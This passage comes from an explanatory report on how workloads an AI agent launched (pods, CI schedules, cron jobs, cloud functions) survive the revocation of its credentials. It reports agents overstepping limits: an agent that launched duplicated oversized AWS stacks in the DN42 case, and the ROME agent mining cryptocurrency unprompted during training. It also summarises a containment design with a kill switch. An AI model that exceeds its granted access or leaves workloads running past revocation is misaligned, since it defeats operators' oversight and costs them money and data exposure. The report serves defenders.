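**Deleting the namespace** is the most thorough of the five actions, but it also destroys the billing program and anything else the retailer keeps there. Deletion can also stall. According to Google Cloud, a namespace stays in a "Terminating" state until Kubernetes has deleted its contents and cleared its finalizers, which are markers that block deletion until a clean-up task has finished. An operator who sees "Terminating" therefore can't assume that the pods have stopped.

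In older versions of Kubernetes, deleting a namespace could briefly give its pods more access. Network policies are rules about which connections a pod may make, and they are stored in the namespace with the pods. The security advisory *CVE-2024-7598* (Ingram, 2025) reported that Kubernetes deleted the contents of a namespace in no defined order. It could therefore remove the network policies first and leave the pods running briefly without restrictions. A dashboard pod that could reach only the company's own servers might then have connected to any address. Kubernetes now deletes pods before network policies, a change that Kubernetes' *KEP-5080* (2024) lists as stable from version 1.34.

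### Services that check the token themselves

Services other than the API server can accept service account tokens. The retailer might run a price service that requires one from each caller. The price service can check a token in two ways, which give different results after an operator deletes a pod.

A service that receives a pod's token can send it to the API server through TokenReview. The API server applies all its own checks, including whether the pod still exists. According to Kubernetes, a TokenReview fails immediately once the pod is deleted.

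Alternatively, the price service can verify the token's signature itself, using the cluster's public key. It then doesn't have to contact the cluster for each request, but it can't detect that the pod is gone, so it accepts the token until the token expires.

Suppose the operator deletes the Deployment at 10:45, and someone has copied a token that a pod received at 10:20. The API server and any service that uses TokenReview will reject the copy. A price service that checks only signatures will accept it until it expires at 11:20, provided the token lists that service as its intended audience. Kubernetes advises services to reject tokens intended for a different audience.

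The 35-minute figure is based on the default token lifetime. An API server setting can extend token lifetimes to as much as a year. An operator relying on expiry should check the expiry time in an actual token instead of assuming an hour.

The Kubernetes documentation recommends TokenReview for services that need to know whether a token is still valid. The retailer would have to switch to TokenReview before an incident, because if a service validates tokens only by signature, an operator can't make it reject a token before expiry without changing the service or the signing key.

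### Exchanging a pod token for cloud credentials

The dashboard reads order data from the retailer's storage on AWS, but AWS doesn't accept a Kubernetes service account as one of its own identities. The retailer could store an AWS key in the cluster, or it could use an alternative that managed Kubernetes services provide. An administrator links a Kubernetes service account to a cloud identity, and pods that run under the account receive short-lived cloud credentials. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes this alternative for the three largest clouds.

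The arrangement has different names. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, it is EKS Pod Identity or IAM Roles for Service Accounts. Microsoft's is Entra Workload ID, and Google's is Workload Identity Federation for GKE. In outline, the retailer's dashboard would get its data as follows:

1. An administrator links the dashboard's service account to an AWS role that may read the orders.
2. The pod's service account token, issued for this purpose, serves as proof of the pod's identity.
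3. AWS checks the proof and issues temporary credentials for the role.
4. The dashboard signs its storage requests with those credentials and obtains new ones before they expire.

The pod now holds two credentials with separate lifetimes. Deleting the pod invalidates its service account token at the API server, but any AWS credentials it has already received keep their original expiry time, because AWS doesn't check whether the pod still exists. A copy of those credentials outside the pod therefore works until they expire or an administrator denies the role's permissions.

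The two lifetimes can also add up. Suppose the operator deletes the dashboard's service account at 10:45 but leaves the pods running. One pod has a token that was issued at 10:20 and lasts an hour. If the cloud verifies only the token's signature, the pod can exchange the token at 11:15 for credentials that last, say, another hour. It could then read orders until 12:15, an hour and a half after the deletion. The API server would have refused the pod since 10:45, so an operator who tested access only against the cluster would wrongly conclude that the dashboard had lost all its access.

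Revoking the AWS role's sessions works better here than it did for the virtual machine, if the operator waits until the pods are gone and their tokens have expired. After that, no one can use the tokens to obtain new credentials, so the revocation lasts. If the operator revokes the sessions while the pods are still running normally, the pods can obtain new credentials.

Deleting the Deployment does not remove the link between the service account and its cloud access. Depending on the platform, that link is stored in an EKS association or the trust policy of an AWS role, in a federated credential in Microsoft Entra, or in a permission policy on Google Cloud. Any pod that later runs under the same service account could receive the same access to the orders, even if someone creates it for an unrelated purpose.

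Podala Narasimha recommends that the platform team own these links. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own namespace might widen its cloud permissions by changing the annotations (attached notes) on a service account.

### A proposal for agents on Kubernetes

The October 2026 paper by Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, presents a design for running AI agents safely on Kubernetes that assumes an attacker already controls the agent. It recommends a separate service account for each agent and each class of server that provides tools to agents, with none using the default account. Pods that don't contact the API server should receive no token, especially those that run code an agent has written. Other tokens should be short-lived and name their audience, and cloud access should come from the exchange described above instead of stored keys.

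The paper also proposes that an agent acting for a person should carry that person's authority along with its own. A gateway would exchange the person's token for a narrower one that names both the person and the agent, and each tool would allow only what both may do. If the retailer's analyst can't read payment records, an agent working for the analyst couldn't read them either. This would limit the agent's own requests but wouldn't by itself limit a Deployment the agent creates, because the pods would run under their own service account.

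Much of this agrees with the Kubernetes project's own advice, which also favors short-lived tokens and withholding tokens from pods that don't need them. The paper goes further by proposing a "kill switch", a single rehearsed action that would revoke the agent's service account and cloud links, scale its pods to zero, cut off their network access and end the agent's sessions at the gateway. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity is enough to stop the agent even if its pod keeps running, because the agent can act only through the gateway.

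That argument covers the agent's own pod. The retailer's dashboard has a different service account, its controller doesn't use the gateway, and none of the steps in the kill switch would affect it. The design does make an unnoticed dashboard less likely, because a person reviews most changes as pull requests before the cluster applies them. After an incident, the retailer would at least have a record of what the agent proposed.

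One of the paper's sample policies would complicate the clean-up. It prevents agents from deleting Deployments or scaling them to zero, a sensible precaution against an agent that attacks production systems. But it would also prevent an agent from removing its own dashboard, so someone else would have to. The policy applies only to Deployments and StatefulSets, which are similar objects for programs that keep data, so it doesn't check the creation of single pods or jobs. The paper presents its policies as illustrations, and a company that adopted this one would need to extend it.

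Podala Narasimha evaluates the design without measurements, using four hypothetical incidents and a table that matches ten threats to the proposed controls based on the author's own judgment. The incidents are a malicious instruction hidden in a log, a tool whose description changes after approval, harmful generated code, and an agent that keeps restarting a broken service. In the author's account, the controls stop the harm in all four, but none involves a workload that remains after its agent has gone.

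The paper proposes future experiments, such as planting malicious instructions in a test cluster and switching off each layer of controls in turn. The author reports no test of the kill switch and no attempt by outside testers to break the design.

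## What happens to build workflows and scheduled jobs when their author loses access?

When the retailer revokes the agent's credential at 10:40, the nightly GitHub workflow and the cron entry on the old server are still only written instructions for a scheduler to run later. The outcome depends on whose authority each scheduler uses for the run. GitHub Actions uses the repository's authority, GitLab uses the schedule owner's, and cron uses a local account with no connection to the cloud.

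### The token GitHub makes for each job

A GitHub workflow is a file in a repository that lists one or more jobs. A job is a series of steps that run on one machine, called a runner. Each job uses a token that GitHub creates for it, rather than the agent's own token.

According to GitHub, the job's token expires when the job finishes or the token reaches its maximum lifetime. A job can run for at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. If the agent had started its workflow by hand at 10:30 as a test, the job could have kept its access to the repository until 16:30.

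On a machine that the customer runs, a job can last five days, but GitHub refreshes the job's token for only 24 hours and advises customers with longer jobs to use a personal access token or another method. A personal access token makes the job depend on a person's credential again, so revoking it cuts off the job's access to the repository.

A leftover job can also start other workflows if its token allows it to trigger workflow_dispatch or repository_dispatch, two events that start workflows on request. Each new job gets a new token. Other events triggered with a job's token, such as code pushes, don't start workflows, even those set to run on every push. GitHub designed it this way to prevent endless loops.

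### From a job to the cloud account

The token gives the nightly job access to the repository but not to AWS. If the job has to publish the rebuilt dashboard to AWS, the retailer can store an AWS key as a GitHub secret. The 10:40 revocation then cuts off the job's access to AWS only if that key is a copy of the agent's.

The retailer can also avoid stored keys by using OpenID Connect, a standard for proving an identity with signed tokens. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes an exchange much like the one for Kubernetes pods:

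1. An administrator sets up trust in AWS that allows particular workflows to request credentials for a particular role.
2. When a job runs, GitHub issues a signed token with details such as the job's repository, branch and workflow.
3. The job presents this token to AWS.
4. AWS compares the details with the conditions on the role and, if they match, issues temporary credentials.

In GitHub's sample, the signed token expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. GitHub says the resulting cloud credentials are available only for the duration of the job. On AWS, though, credentials copied out of the job can keep working after it ends, just as a pod's copied AWS credentials can keep working after the pod is gone.

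The role's conditions usually check the token's subject, a line of text that identifies the workflow. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that the default subject combines the repository with an environment (a named deployment target), a pull request marker or a branch. For the retailer's nightly job, it might be "repo:retailer/dashboard:ref:refs/heads/main". The user account behind the run is in a separate field called the actor. A role that checks only the default subject accepts any workflow on the main branch, including one whose author has left.

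The subject used to contain only names, so if the retailer gave up its GitHub name and left the trust in AWS, a stranger who registered that name could produce a matching subject. For repositories created after 15 July 2026, the subject also contains the numeric IDs of the owner and the repository. Older repositories keep the old format unless the customer opts in to the new one, renames the repository or transfers it. Renaming a repository during a clean-up can therefore accidentally cut off AWS access for the nightly job and every other workflow whose role expects the old subject.

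### Self-hosted runners

Customers can register their own machines with GitHub to run jobs. An agent with enough permission could register a virtual machine it had started. The set-up command uses a registration token once, and the machine then connects with its own credentials, so revoking the agent's GitHub token doesn't disconnect it. If the machine also has an AWS role, its jobs may be able to use that role without the exchange above.

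Switching the machine off doesn't remove the runner from GitHub. According to GitHub's *Removing self-hosted runners*, the runner stays listed as "Offline" and can take jobs again once someone restarts it. GitHub removes a runner automatically only after it has failed to connect for more than 14 days, so if the retailer's technicians shut the machine down on Monday and a colleague restarts it on Friday, it can run jobs again.

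An ephemeral runner limits this problem. GitHub automatically de-registers one after a single job, and removes an unused one that has not connected for more than a day. The customer still has to arrange for the machine to be wiped, or any file or cron entry the job left there will remain after GitHub de-registers the runner.

### Which departures stop a GitHub schedule?

GitHub associates each scheduled workflow with an actor, which is a user account. In a 2024 forum question, *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a customer moving to GitHub said they expected to have nightly workflows in one to two thousand repositories. The customer understood the documentation at the time to mean that a schedule stopped when the person who had last set it left the organisation. Under that rule, one resignation could stop hundreds of jobs until someone re-enabled each of them.

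Under GitHub's current rule, described in *Events that trigger workflows*, removing a user from an organisation doesn't stop the scheduled workflows that have the user as their actor. The user's account must still be active, meaning that nobody has suspended or deleted it.

Whether someone's scheduled workflows keep running after they leave a company depends on the kind of account they used. Some companies use Enterprise Managed Users, which are accounts the company controls through its staff directory. The scheduled workflows stop if the directory deprovisions the account, but continue if an administrator only removes it from one of the company's organisations on GitHub. Other companies let staff use personal accounts, and GitHub's *How should I offboard users?* notes that these people can still sign in after the company has removed them. Their accounts stay active, so their scheduled workflows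 should continue too.

GitHub's rule concerns accounts and doesn't mention tokens. The schedule is in a file in the repository, and each job gets its own token, so revoking only the agent's token should not affect the 02:00 run. This is an inference from the design, but the retailer could test it by scheduling a harmless workflow from a spare account, revoking the account's token and checking whether the workflow still runs.

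Suspending the agent's account should stop the schedule, but a colleague can restart it without meaning to. If someone with write access changes a deactivated workflow's schedule, GitHub reactivates the workflow and makes that person its actor. An earlier edition of GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* said that other edits to the file don't do this. Suppose the retailer suspends the agent's account, and in November a colleague moves the job from 02:00 to 03:00 to avoid clashing with a backup. The job resumes under the colleague's name. If the AWS role accepts only certain actors and the colleague is one of them, the job also regains its cloud access.

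Someone who changes the repository's default branch also becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. GitHub runs scheduled workflows only from the default branch, so if the agent's workflow file is on another branch, its schedule has no effect until someone merges the file or makes that branch the default.

Several details make it hard to tell whether a schedule has stopped:

- GitHub sends notifications to the user who last changed the timetable. For the retailer that is the agent's account, which perhaps nobody reads.
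- Times are in UTC unless the workflow specifies a time zone. A job set for 02:00 starts at 22:00 the evening before in New York during the summer.
- GitHub can delay scheduled runs when demand is high, especially at the start of each hour, and may drop some of them. A job that hasn't appeared by 02:05 may still start, and one that misses a night may run the next.
- In public repositories, GitHub disables scheduled workflows after 60 days without activity. It mentions no such limit for private ones.

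The workflow may also have triggers besides its schedule. A push to the repository can start a workflow even if the workflow file isn't on the default branch, so deleting the schedule from the file may not stop the workflow from running again.

### GitLab runs a schedule as its owner

GitLab, another service for hosting and building code, ties a schedule much more closely to a person. According to GitLab's *Scheduled pipelines*, whoever creates a schedule becomes its owner, and the pipeline (GitLab's term for a set of jobs) runs with the owner's permissions. For example, if the agent's GitLab account could deploy to the live website, its nightly pipeline could too.

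Removing a schedule's owner is more effective on GitLab than on GitHub. According to GitLab, a schedule may become inactive if its owner is blocked or removed from the project. GitLab's guidance does not cover revoked tokens. Since the schedule belongs to an account and not to a token, revoking only the token should leave it running, but operators should test this before relying on it.

An inactive schedule remains in the project, and a maintainer can reactivate it by choosing "Take ownership". The pipeline then runs with the maintainer's permissions. If these are broader than the agent's were, a maintainer trying to fix what looks like a broken schedule would give the agent's pipeline more access than it ever had.

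Testing a schedule by hand can also mislead, because GitLab uses the permissions of the person who presses the run button instead of the schedule owner's. If the retailer's administrator starts the agent's pipeline this way and it reaches the live website, that doesn't show whether the next scheduled run can reach it.

A GitLab schedule can also hold variables that are available only to its own runs. If the agent stored a cloud key there, the key keeps working until someone deactivates it, and a maintainer who takes over the schedule also takes over the key.

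Under GitLab's approach, routine jobs can fail when their owners leave, which is what worried the customer on GitHub's forum. Some build services let customers run a schedule under a system account so that it doesn't depend on one person, but then removing an agent's account doesn't stop a schedule the agent created.

### Cron and systemd timers

Cron is much simpler than either service. On the retailer's server, a background program checks the cron tables every minute and starts any command that is due, under the local user account that the table specifies. This doesn't require anyone to log in, so the 23:00 job still runs after the agent loses its login.

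Cron also starts commands with only a few environment variables, so it doesn't pass on cloud credentials set in the session where the agent wrote the entry. If the agent's key existed only in that session, the evening copy to the cloud fails from the first night. The command needs the server's role or a key file when it runs.

A scheduled job that fails after the revocation can start working again if someone puts a new key in the file it reads. Suppose the command uses AWS's command-line tool with its default settings, and the agent's key was in the account's credentials file. After the revocation, AWS refuses the upload every evening. In December a technician replaces the revoked key with a new one so that a different script will work, and the agent's job starts uploading again that night.

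Removing the local account has less predictable effects. Common versions of cron skip a user's table if the user no longer exists. But some ways of deleting a user leave the table on the disk, and its jobs can start running again if someone later creates a user with the same name. Locking the account's password usually doesn't stop cron, because cron doesn't use the password. Each entry in the system-wide table names the user it runs as, often the administrator account, "root", and a job that runs as root doesn't depend on the agent's account.

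Most Linux systems also have systemd, which manages background services and can use timers to start them at set times. A system-wide service runs as root unless its settings name another user. If that user no longer exists, the service fails to start.

Users can also have personal timers, which normally run only while the user is logged in. Ending the agent's last session on the server would stop them unless someone has turned on lingering, a setting that keeps a user's services running after logout.

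A systemd timer can also be set to make up for missed runs. If the server is off at 23:00, a timer with this option starts the job soon after the server comes back on. Ordinary cron skips the missed run and waits until the next evening.

### Scheduled tasks in agent products

*Untracked Agent Decommissioning*, an entry in Pillar Security's list of AI risks, gives the example of a retired pilot agent whose nightly task stays active for months. The example is hypothetical, but agent products now make such tasks easy to create. Their built-in schedulers store a prompt instead of a command, and each run usually starts a new agent session.

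Anthropic offers several kinds of scheduled task in Claude Code, its coding agent, and scheduled tasks in its chat assistant as well. Other companies' products may work differently, so an operator has to check where each product stores its schedule and which accounts it uses.

**Cloud tasks** run on Anthropic's servers by default, whether or not the user's computer is on. A task consists of a prompt, the repositories it works on and a set of connectors, which are links to services such as Slack. It belongs to the user's individual Claude account and is not shared with colleagues. The task acts through the user's linked accounts, so its GitHub commits and Slack messages appear under the user's name. A new task includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes some.

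At the scheduled time, the agent treats the saved prompt as its assignment. Anthropic explains that the trigger shows only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt earlier. The prompt therefore can't count as a person's approval of anything the agent does during the run. In the usual mode, a separate model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need approval, and after repeated blocks the run waits for a person to answer.

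Suppose an analyst at the retailer has a cloud task that updates the dashboard's code every night. Revoking the AWS key that the retailer gave its agent affects this task only if the task uses the same key. The task may have a different key stored in its environment (the settings for the machine it runs on), and the default network settings let it reach the cloud providers' APIs.

If the analyst's connection to GitHub is missing or has expired, the task skips its runs. If the analyst reconnects within 72 hours, the task resumes on its own. After 72 hours the task turns off, and the analyst has to turn it back on. An administrator who cuts the connection on Tuesday morning may find the task running again on Thursday because the analyst reconnected GitHub for other work.

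Losing a connector is harder to notice because the task can still run without it. Anthropic's list of past runs marks a run as successful if the session ended without a reported failure, and only the transcript shows that connector tools were missing. An administrator who has disconnected Slack has to read the transcript to see what the task could still do.

A user can pause or delete a task. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn off scheduled tasks for the whole organisation, which also stops existing ones. A task may also have a trigger that lets another program start it with a token. The token can start only that task, and deleting the token takes effect immediately.

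**Desktop tasks** run on the user's own computer, with access to its files and tools. Anthropic stores the prompt in a file in the user's home folder but keeps the schedule elsewhere, so users can't unschedule a task by deleting a line, as they would with cron. They change the schedule in the app or by asking Claude. Deleting a task in the app leaves its folder and prompt on the disk.

Desktop tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. When the app starts or the computer wakes, the app checks for runs missed in the past seven days and starts one catch-up run for each task that missed any. If the retailer takes an analyst's laptop on Friday and a technician opens the app on Monday to look at the tasks, a task that was due over the weekend may start unexpectedly.

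The /loop command repeats a prompt within an open Claude Code session. Anthropic says that closing the session stops the repetition, but resuming the session usually restores it.

### Comparing the schedulers

In the table, "token" means the credential the author used to create the schedule, and "account" means the author's account with the service or on the server. Where an entry uses "should", the result follows from how the product works, but the product's documentation doesn't cover that case.

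| Scheduler | Whose authority a run uses | Revoking the author's token | Removing the author's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | The repository's app, plus any cloud identity the job can obtain | The schedule should continue | The schedule continues if the user only leaves the organisation, and stops if the account is suspended or deleted |
| GitLab | The schedule's owner | The schedule should continue | The schedule may become inactive until a maintainer takes it over |
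| Cron | The local user that the table specifies | The job still starts, but loses any access that depended on a copy of the token | Cron usually skips the deleted user's own table, but runs entries under other users |
| Systemd timer | The user named in the service's settings, or root | The job still starts, with the same loss of access as under cron | The service fails if it names the deleted user, and otherwise continues |
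| Claude cloud task | The Claude user, through linked accounts | If the GitHub connection is lost, the task skips runs and turns off after 72 hours | The task should stop with the Claude account |
| Claude desktop task | The user of the computer, with the tools set up there | The task still starts, but tools that need the token fail | The task should stop, because each run needs a Claude sign-in |

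The retailer revoked the agent's credential at 10:40 but removed no accounts. At 23:00, cron starts the log copy on the old server. The upload succeeds if the server has an AWS role that allows it. If the command instead uses a copy of the agent's key, AWS rejects the key, and cron tries again every evening. At 02:00, GitHub creates a token for the nightly job, which rebuilds the dashboard's code as planned. If the job exchanges its identity for an AWS role, AWS accepts the exchange.

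Suspending the agent's GitHub account would have stopped the 02:00 run. If the agent had its own account on the server, deleting that account would have stopped the 23:00 copy. If it shared an account with the retailer's other scripts, deleting the account would have stopped those scripts too, so the retailer would have had to remove the agent's line from the cron table instead.

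## What has it cost to leave such workloads running?

By the next morning, the retailer is paying for computing it no longer wants. Unsupervised programs can still read its order data. If an administrator has declared the clean-up finished, someone may have to reopen it when one of the five workloads turns up again.

The bill, the continued access and the reopened incident are separate problems, and a workload with a tiny bill can have very wide access. Suppose the order-processing machine costs 20 cents an hour, or about $1,750 a year. A company with a large cloud account may never notice that charge, but the machine's role lets it read ten years of orders the whole time.

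The cost of continued access is harder to estimate than the cost of computing time. By default, the AWS event log doesn't record reads of individual files in storage, so the retailer may be unable to show which files the machine opened after 10:40. It might then have to assume that the machine read everything its role allowed.

A reopened incident takes up staff time twice, and the workload may do harm in between, while nobody is looking for it. If the old server's log copy starts uploading again in December, the people who handled the original revocation will probably have moved on.

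Published cases mostly describe the bill, because it gives people an exact figure to report.

### The DN42 case

DN42 is a volunteer network whose members practise running internet infrastructure by linking their own small networks together. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, network operator Lan Tian (2026) describes how an account named JertLinc3522 contacted the project on 9 May 2026. The account introduced itself as an AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. It asked the administrators to register it because its instructions didn't let it write code in repositories. It also said that the AWS key its user had provided would expire the following week.

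The volunteers closed the request and pointed the agent to the registration guide. When it replied that it couldn't write code without its user's permission, they told it to ask for that permission. It later submitted a proposed change to the registry.

Meanwhile, the agent was preparing to scan the network from AWS. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given it full access to the AWS account. It chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and Lambda functions. The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare, although just one of these machines has a faster connection than that. Many DN42 members run their part of the network on small rented servers,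 and commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the whole job.

The agent described its resources in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates everything listed in a template as a group called a stack. It applied the template repeatedly, and AWS created another copy of the stack each time. Applying a template under an existing stack's name normally updates that stack, so the agent probably used a new name for each copy.

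The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card. They wrote on the agent's proposed change that they had stopped it because of the cost. About an hour afterwards, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in Ethereum. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894.

The evidence for these figures is thin. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, points out that they rest on Lan Tian's post and the operator's own statements. The original request is behind a sign-in, and the public archive of the mailing list doesn't contain the email. Someone asking for donations also has a reason to exaggerate a bill. One DN42 member suspected a scam from the start and thought the first message didn't read like an agent's work, but couldn't see what anyone would gain from it.

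The deadline is also odd, because neither long-term keys nor temporary credentials on AWS expire after a week. The operator may have planned to revoke the key by hand, or the agent may have misdescribed the deadline. Either way, the deadline applied only to new requests, and AWS would have kept charging for machines the agent had already started.

### How much of the bill did the machines explain?

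Neither InfoQ nor Kelly gives an itemised bill, but a rough calculation shows how little the five original machines could have cost. Assume that one m8g.12xlarge costs $2.15 an hour, approximately AWS's standard rate in Northern Virginia. Five of them running for 24 hours then cost:

5 × $2.15 × 24 = $258

That is about 4% of the $6,531 bill, which leaves roughly $6,270 unexplained. Even at three times the assumed price, the machines would account for less than an eighth of the bill.

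The operator blamed the duplicated stacks. Machines alone would account for the whole charge only if about 25 copies of the stack had run for the full day, which is 125 machines with 6,000 virtual processors in total. AWS limits how many processors a customer can run at once, and a small customer's limit is usually far lower than that, so the machines were probably only part of the cost.

The load balancers and functions in each copy would have added to the cost. Outgoing traffic might have added much more, because AWS charges for data that leaves its network. At 9 cents a gigabyte, one hour of traffic at the 20 gigabits per second that the agent planned would cost about $810, so eight hours would cover the missing amount. But it's unclear whether the scan ever ran near that speed, and the machines may have run for more or less than a day.

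An estimate of what a leftover workload will cost should therefore include its traffic and the other services it uses, as well as the machine. A search for machines alone could miss most of the spending.

### The hours before someone notices

An unwanted workload costs roughly its hourly spending multiplied by the hours until someone stops it. *When Generating Amazon GuardDuty Sample Findings Resulted in a $200 Charge* (2026) describes a small example from a consultant at Classmethod. The consultant had set up a function that forwarded each warning from GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, to AWS DevOps Agent, an AI agent that investigates problems and costs $30 an hour. Generating sample warnings for testing set off 406 investigations. AWS ran them one after another, for about 6.87 hours in total, and charged about $200.

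The function had no limit on how many warnings it would forward, so one test created hours of queued work. The author found the cost afterwards in Cost Explorer, AWS's tool for viewing spending.

Hourly spending in the DN42 case was probably rising. The $6,531 bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. If the agent added copies of its stack at a steady pace and none stopped, spending would have started near zero and reached about $544 an hour by the end of the day. The table compares this pattern with constant spending. Both match the reported bill at 24 hours, and the 36-hour row assumes that nothing changes after the first day.

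| Time until someone stops everything | Total if spending is steady | Total if spending keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $68 | Less than $1 |
| 1 hour | $272 | $11 |
| 8 hours | $2,177 | $726 |
| 24 hours | $6,531 | $6,531 |
| 36 hours | $9,797 | $14,695 |

When hourly spending rises steadily, the total grows with the square of the time, so each hour of delay costs more than the one before. If the operator revokes the agent's key after 24 hours but leaves the machines running, the agent can't add more copies, but spending stays at $544 an hour. The next day then costs about $13,060, twice as much as the first.

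**Billing alarms** are slow because AWS takes time to calculate what a customer has used. InfoQ reports that the data in Cost Explorer can be up to 24 hours old. AWS Budgets, which warns customers when spending passes a threshold, relies on the same delayed data. According to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly, AWS updates billing data at least once a day and Budgets up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. If the two delays add up, a warning could arrive about 36 hours after a launch.

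Budgets can also respond automatically when spending passes the threshold, in AWS's example by applying a policy that denies permission to create more resources. Like revoking the agent's key, this prevents new launches but leaves existing machines running.

**Launch alarms** use the event log, where a request to start a machine appears within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts whenever someone launches a large machine type. In the table, acting on such an alert within an hour keeps the bill to $272 or less. If the alert arrives at 03:00 and nobody reads it until 11:00, the eight-hour row applies.

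A launch alert limited to large machines would not have fired for the retailer's hourly function, and an alert on every launch would fire constantly in a busy account. A billing alarm is slow, but it also covers traffic and other charges that don't begin with a launch. It won't help with a machine that costs $4.80 a day, because no sensible threshold is that low.

Billing data can also be wrong. In July 2026, AWS sent customers estimated bills of billions or even trillions of dollars (TechSpot, *AWS billing goes haywire*, 2026). One customer, whose account had never cost more than two cents a month, received an alert for $1.5 billion. AWS traced the fault to unit prices in the system that estimates bills. It paused that system, and repairs took longer than it had expected. In the meantime, those estimates would not have helped a customer spot a runaway agent.

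Some spending stops when an administrator revokes the key. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. Intruders had copied long-term keys from one of its machines and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. The intruders needed no machines in the agency's account, and each request depended on the stolen keys, so deactivating the keys would have ended the charges.

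A leftover workload whose role allows it to use Bedrock would be a worse problem. It could spend money as quickly as the intruders did, about $580 an hour on average, and deactivating the agent's key wouldn't stop it.

### Intruders who prepare for the clean-up

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes intruders who used customers' stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital money by running heavy calculations on someone else's computers. The intruders expected someone to remove the workloads they launched. AWS first detected the campaign on 2 November 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that it was still under way.

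The intruders had credentials that gave them almost full control of each account, and their mining programs were running within 10 minutes of their first access. They used two AWS services at once. On ECS, which runs containers, they created dozens of clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack. On EC2, they created 14 Auto Scaling groups, each set to start with 20 machines and allowed to grow to 999. When they reached the limits on those groups, they launched more machines directly.

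AWS does not report what customers paid. If all 14 groups reached their starting size, a customer would have 280 extra machines. At an assumed average of $1 an hour each, that is $6,720 a day, not counting the containers or the machines launched directly. The intruders also chose machine types with graphics processors, which can cost considerably more than that hourly rate.

A launch alarm that took 15 minutes to reach someone would have arrived after the mining began, but by then those 280 machines would have cost only about $70. With a billing alarm, the customer might have found out the next day.

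The intruders also made removal harder by turning on a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a machine until someone turns the setting off. AWS warns that this can disrupt automatic clean-up tools as well as people. A script that deletes suspicious machines could fail on every one of them, and an administrator who didn't check the results could believe the machines were gone.

Deleting the machines one at a time also wouldn't end the incident, because an Auto Scaling group replaces missing machines. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* describes a similar problem without an intruder. A customer creates a machine with OpsWorks, an older AWS service for managing servers, and later deletes it through the EC2 console. OpsWorks treats the machine as failed and restarts it, so the charges resume.

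While the mining was running, the intruders also left behind a function with a public web address that anyone could call without signing in. They added a new user with its own password and access key, and full permission to use AWS's email service. AWS suspects they intended to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

Deactivating the stolen key would have stopped neither the mining nor the new user. Removing every mining machine would then have returned the bill to normal, but someone could still have sent email in the company's name, so a customer watching only the bill could close the incident too early.

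The function is harder to assess. AWS says that the intruders gave the function's role only basic permissions, which normally let a function write logs and little else. It could still run on request after the stolen key stopped working, but it probably couldn't reach the customer's data. The risk would be greater if the intruders could change the function's code or role.

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, described a 2025 intrusion in which the intruder set up a function that could create new users in the victim's account when called from outside. The function had its own role, so it didn't depend on the stolen key. Even if the victim revoked that key and deleted every unfamiliar user, the intruder could call the function to get a new user.

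Running such a function costs almost nothing, and it may be idle for weeks, so neither a billing alarm nor a list of running machines would reveal it. Among these cases, it is the clearest example of a workload that does harm mainly by reopening an incident. The retailer's agent had no reason to build one, but an agent with broad permissions might create a function that manages users as an ordinary part of setting up an application. After the project ends, that function would create the same risk, whatever the agent intended.

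### Mining on machines that were already running

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that an agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency without being told to. They were training it by having it carry out tasks with tools and code, and it used some of the graphics processors assigned to its training to do the mining.

Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged suspicious connections from the training servers. The researchers at first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an outside intruder. They found the cause by comparing the alert times with records of the agent's activity.

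The mining mainly took computing time away from training. An alarm for newly launched machines wouldn't have helped, because the mining ran on machines the researchers had started. A billing alarm probably wouldn't have either, since Alibaba had already set those processors aside for training. The firewall caught the mining because the program had to contact other computers.

The same check could reveal some leftover workloads. The retailer's firewall might flag its old server uploading files every evening to a storage bucket that no current project uses. It would be less likely to flag the order-processing machine, whose traffic to the company's own storage looks much like any other program's.

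### Has an agent's workload outlived a revoked key?

None of these cases includes a report of an agent's workload that kept running after its operator revoked the agent's credential. In the DN42 case, the operator stopped the agent, but nobody reports whether a key was revoked or when the machines were shut down. Human intruders launched the workloads in the mining campaign and in Datadog's case. ROME's mining took place during its training, under the researchers' own accounts.

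The closest report is a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *I Pressed Stop, Deep Research Pressed Continue*. The user says they stopped a session of Google's Deep Research agent, found a charge of £187.74 the next morning, and then deleted their keys. A Google employee replied that the charge looked wrong and asked for details so that Google could investigate. It is unclear from the post whether the agent kept working after the user stopped it. The case also differs from a cloud workload that outlives a revoked credential, because the user had only stopped a session and the agent was running on Google's own service.

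The main reason to expect workloads to outlive revocation therefore comes from the platforms' own documentation of how they renew credentials. The DN42 case is evidence that an agent can launch far more than its operator expected. The mining campaign and Datadog's case show that workloads and new users can be set up to survive the loss of the key that created them.

These sources contain no information on how often this happens with agents. The published cases also lean towards large bills and deliberate attacks, which people notice and have a reason to write about. The owner of a forgotten machine that costs $4.80 a day and breaks nothing has no such reason, even if the machine can read every order the company has taken.

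## How can everything an agent launched be found?

In our hypothetical example, the retailer's administrator revokes the agent's access at 10:40 and then needs a list of what the agent started. The administrator knows only that the agent had broad access for forty minutes, and doesn't know that it started five workloads.

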